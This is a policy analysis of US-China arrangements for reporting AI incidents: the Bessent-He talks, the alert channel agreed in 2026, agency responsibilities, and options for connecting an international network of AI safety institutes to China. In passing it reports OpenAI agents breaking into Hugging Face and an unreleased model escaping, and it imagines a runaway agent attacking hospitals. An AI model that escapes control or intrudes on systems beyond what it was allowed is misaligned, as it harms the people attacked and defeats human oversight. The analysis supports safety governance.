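One practical obstacle was that China had no obvious institute to send to San Francisco. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025, three months after the Network's launch. Political obstacles were also growing by then, and the American government came to treat CAISI's work in the Network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from the summer of 2026, adds that American officials, including CAISI's,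 had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers even at international meetings that both attended.

Chinese officials object to selective groupings in general. On 16 November 2026, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The same objection would apply to the Network, though Mao was not talking about it.

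### China's counterpart and its emergency plans

CnAISDA is a network of existing Chinese institutions rather than a government agency. Its members include a Tsinghua University institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies close to the industry ministry. Its backers include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who took part in the 2024 Venice meeting that called for emergency preparedness agreements.

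The association does not test models, although several of its members do. The Shanghai laboratory has published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI. The Beijing academy is harder for Americans to work with because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. The Network would have to look among these members for a Chinese colleague who could read a model's logs, but none of them can speak for the Chinese government.

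China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, is the clearest guide to the country's official thinking about AI emergencies. The national committee for cybersecurity standards issued it with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it grades risks by severity.

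Help with such weapons and loss of control are also two of the three events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately. Chinese and foreign officials could therefore probably agree, at least on paper, on what counts as a serious event. They would still need a procedure for telling each other about one. CNCERT/CC might be a sensible place to start, since it already handles computer emergencies and helped write the framework.

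Beijing has also built its own international forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping promoted at a summit in November 2025. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at the Shanghai AI conference on 17 July 2026. Including China, that makes 29 countries, almost three times the Network's membership. If they exchanged emergency contacts among themselves, there would be two lists of contact points and no agreed way to pass messages between them.

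### The talks that lapsed after Geneva

The first attempt at official talks came under President Biden. The two presidents agreed on an AI dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to an account from Fudan University. A National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

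That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing. The delegates were diplomats and security generalists, and neither delegation came from a body that could both assess advanced models and decide what to do about them.

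More than two years passed without another official AI dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) called this remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had occurred. Xiao argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

### From a proposal to an agreed channel

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews. Sources told Reuters in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation at talks in September (Quartz, 2026).

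Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that the two leading AI powers needed more transparency (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

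Four days later Xi was at the White House. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but they last updated their article on the afternoon of 25 September. That night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and a channel for incidents, and China confirmed both the next day.

The two governments described the same events differently:

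| Occasion in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing summit | Informal confirmation of a dialogue | A government dialogue on AI |
| 20 September, New York talks | A proposed "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security | Talks on issues "relating to AI" |
| 25 and 26 September, after the Washington summit | A channel for "SI incidents"; next exchange by November | A channel for AI-related incidents; next round in November |
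| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI | Xi called for coordination against AI security risks |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "AI". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could leave a duty officer unsure whether a fraud carried out with an ordinary chatbot counts as a "super intelligence incident".

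The channel is also less formal than a military arrangement from the same summit. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. For AI incidents, they announced only that they would set up a channel. The phrase "without a formal AI agreement" was therefore wrong about the channel, though close to right about its legal weight.

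### What the channel would cover

Bessent's first description, in September, covered incidents that could affect national security. By November the description had changed to serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious and involved American models, so Washington might have to tell Beijing about it under the November wording. But the known victim was an American company, so Washington could argue under the September wording that China's security was never at stake.

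In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian listed what the November talks needed to settle. The two sides would first have to agree what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two governments had left the specifics for November because time had been very short in September.

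The last item on that list is the most surprising, because a Chinese demand for consequences would go further than the nuclear and health agreements, which set no penalties. It may have been only an opening position or one commentator's idea, but it suggests that somebody close to the talks had thought about what happens when a government stays silent.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would run the alert channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury will not necessarily run it.

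### Beijing's answer and the Shenzhen meeting

On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position on AI. The reporter said that China had long favoured a broad, multilateral approach, that the Americans preferred something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new channel looked more like the American idea. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

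Guo's answer would allow Beijing to accept a direct line to Washington for emergencies without accepting that a small group of governments should write the rules. A proposal that separated the emergency line from rule-making would have a better chance in Beijing than one that looked like an invitation to join an American-led group.

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That is close to the Network's work, and CAISI has most of the American government's experience with such testing.

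Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but said the leaders had not discussed a definition of superintelligence. It is unclear whether the separate November dialogue took place or whether anyone now answers the channel.

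The United States had also tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists this among the things that could strain relations again. The Geneva talks ended when an administration changed, and a dispute over chips could end the current talks too.

### Why neither capital has one office for this

Asia Society argues that the problem comes from how each government divides responsibility, as well as from distrust. To handle a dangerous model, a government has to test it, judge the threat to national security, deal with the company and talk to the other government. In both Washington and Beijing, different offices do these jobs. The offices that understand the models best have little authority, and the ones with authority cannot assess a model by themselves.

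| Task | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Several members of CnAISDA |
| Security powers | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | The state security and public security ministries; the armed forces |
| Dealing with companies | The Commerce Department | The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the state planning commission |
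| Diplomacy | The State Department; the Treasury for these talks | The foreign ministry; He Lifeng for the September talks |

Suppose engineers at a Shanghai company lose control of an agent at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in December, when it is 1 p.m. on Friday in Washington, and the agent starts breaking into American hospitals. The company might call the Cyberspace Administration, which licenses its chatbot, or the police. Either would have to involve the foreign ministry, which lacks both the technical staff to explain the logs and the rank to instruct the security agencies. If the ministry hesitated, the decision might have to go up to the party leadership before anyone called Washington.

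If the warning then went to the Treasury, the American side would also have to find the right people. Asia Society points out that the department is not traditionally a major player in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. The staff would need CISA to warn the hospitals and CAISI to help them understand the agent. They could probably reach both at 1 p.m. on a Friday, but it would be harder at 7 p.m.

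CAISI has also been an unsteady partner. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Its experts know things that would matter in an emergency but could share almost none of them with a Chinese caller.

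Suspicion makes the technical part even harder. Chinese researchers argue that properly assessing a model's safety requires access to it, which people in Washington can easily see as an attempt to obtain American technology. Beijing sees American companies working closely with security agencies and may conclude that an American test of a Chinese model is a form of spying. Asia Society expects one or two years of talks to produce several limited arrangements at different levels, starting with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse.

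This diagnosis fits negotiations about testing better than it fits alerts. Two governments negotiating how to test models need experts with authority on both sides. Passing on a message such as "one of our agents is attacking your hospitals from these addresses" requires only two duty officers with permission to speak. The missing offices matter more after the message arrives, when somebody has to check it and act on it.

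### Accepting a partial system

The Network's members could set up contact points among themselves, without China. These would cover most of the companies that build the most capable models, and no member would have to negotiate with Beijing first. Members could also learn a good deal about Chinese models without any alert. AISI tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by using their open versions.

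Testing released models does not help with an incident that happens before release. If an unreleased model escaped in Hangzhou, as one did at OpenAI, the first sign foreign institutes would see is damage coming from Chinese servers. A runaway agent's attack on a hospital could look exactly like an attack by Chinese intelligence.

A partial system keeps secrets safe but leaves governments more likely to misread each other. Officials in Washington might prefer it anyway, because it gives China nothing. Beijing would probably call it another closed circle and put more effort into the Shanghai organisation. Singapore and South Korea might also object, since they trade heavily with China and would be among the first affected by an accident there.

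The gap is smaller for biological emergencies, which China already has to report to WHO, although its late reply about the Wuhan cases shows that this duty doesn't guarantee a prompt response. There is no such duty to report an AI agent that gets loose on the internet.

### Admitting China to alerts only

Under a second arrangement, China would name a contact point and join the Network's alert list, but stay out of its testing exercises and other research. A Chinese duty officer could then warn all ten members with a single message, so Kenya, for example, would not have to wait for Washington to pass on a warning about servers in Nairobi. A member with a problem in its own laboratory could also warn Beijing directly.

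Sharing alerts is difficult because an alert describes a weakness. Suppose thieves have copied an American model's weights. The members want help finding the thieves, but officials in Washington may suspect that they work for China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the reasons for mistrust between the two countries. An alert sent to Beijing would then reveal to the suspects what the investigators know. China would run a similar risk whenever it reported an accident, because four of the ten recipients belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

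Members might respond by leaving out of every alert anything they would not want China to read. Members such as Kenya, which cannot get the details through intelligence partners, would then learn very little. Keeping two contact lists would avoid this. The ten members could use one among themselves for events such as stolen model weights, and use the other, which would include China, only for dangers that China could help contain or that threatened it too.

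The objections would still be considerable. Washington has already offered to exchange alerts with Beijing, so it can't easily object to that in principle, but it could object to the forum. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while in Shenzhen, and critics in Washington might see an alert list as the first step towards it.

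China would be joining a body whose rules it did not write, on worse terms than the other members. It might ask to take part in the research in return for its cooperation. It is also unclear which Chinese body should be listed as the contact. CnAISDA looks most like an institute but has no authority to speak for the government. The foreign ministry could do so but would need somebody else to explain the alert.

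### Linking the Network to the bilateral channel

The members could also keep China outside the Network and rely on the channel that Trump and Xi have agreed on. If Beijing warned Washington of a runaway agent, American officials would pass the warning to the other nine members, and they would also relay the members' warnings to Beijing. This option requires the least of both governments, because their leaders have already endorsed the channel and nobody has to settle China's status in the Network.

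It also makes everyone else dependent on the United States. Suppose the American contact point has a 90% chance of answering a call from China within an hour, and Kenya's has the same chance of answering the Americans within the next hour. The warning then reaches Kenya within two hours about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), if the Americans forward it at once. They might not, since they may have told only some members about the cryptography discovery before it became public.

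Fewer people would see each message than on a shared list, which lowers the intelligence risk. But Beijing may tell Washington less if it knows that nine more governments will hear about it, and intelligence agencies usually expect to be asked before anyone passes on what they have shared. American officials might then have to choose between keeping a Chinese confidence and warning an ally. They would be more likely to make the right choice if both sides had agreed beforehand on a short text that the recipient may always forward, stating the kind of event, the systems at risk and what to switch off.

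Beijing would probably dislike letting Washington describe Chinese accidents to other governments. Washington may not want to be obliged to forward anything. France might wonder why a warning about a French model should travel to Beijing through the United States. A second member with its own line to China would ease all three worries. Singapore is a plausible choice, since it has done more of the Network's joint testing than almost any other member and is not part of the Five Eyes.

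Even with these faults, the link looks like the best of the three arrangements to try first. It covers the most dangerous gap, between the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, and the members can abandon it without disrupting anything else. Washington and Beijing could begin with a message that contains no sensitive information. They could then test the line twice a year, outside working hours in both capitals, and tell the Network how long the other side took to answer.
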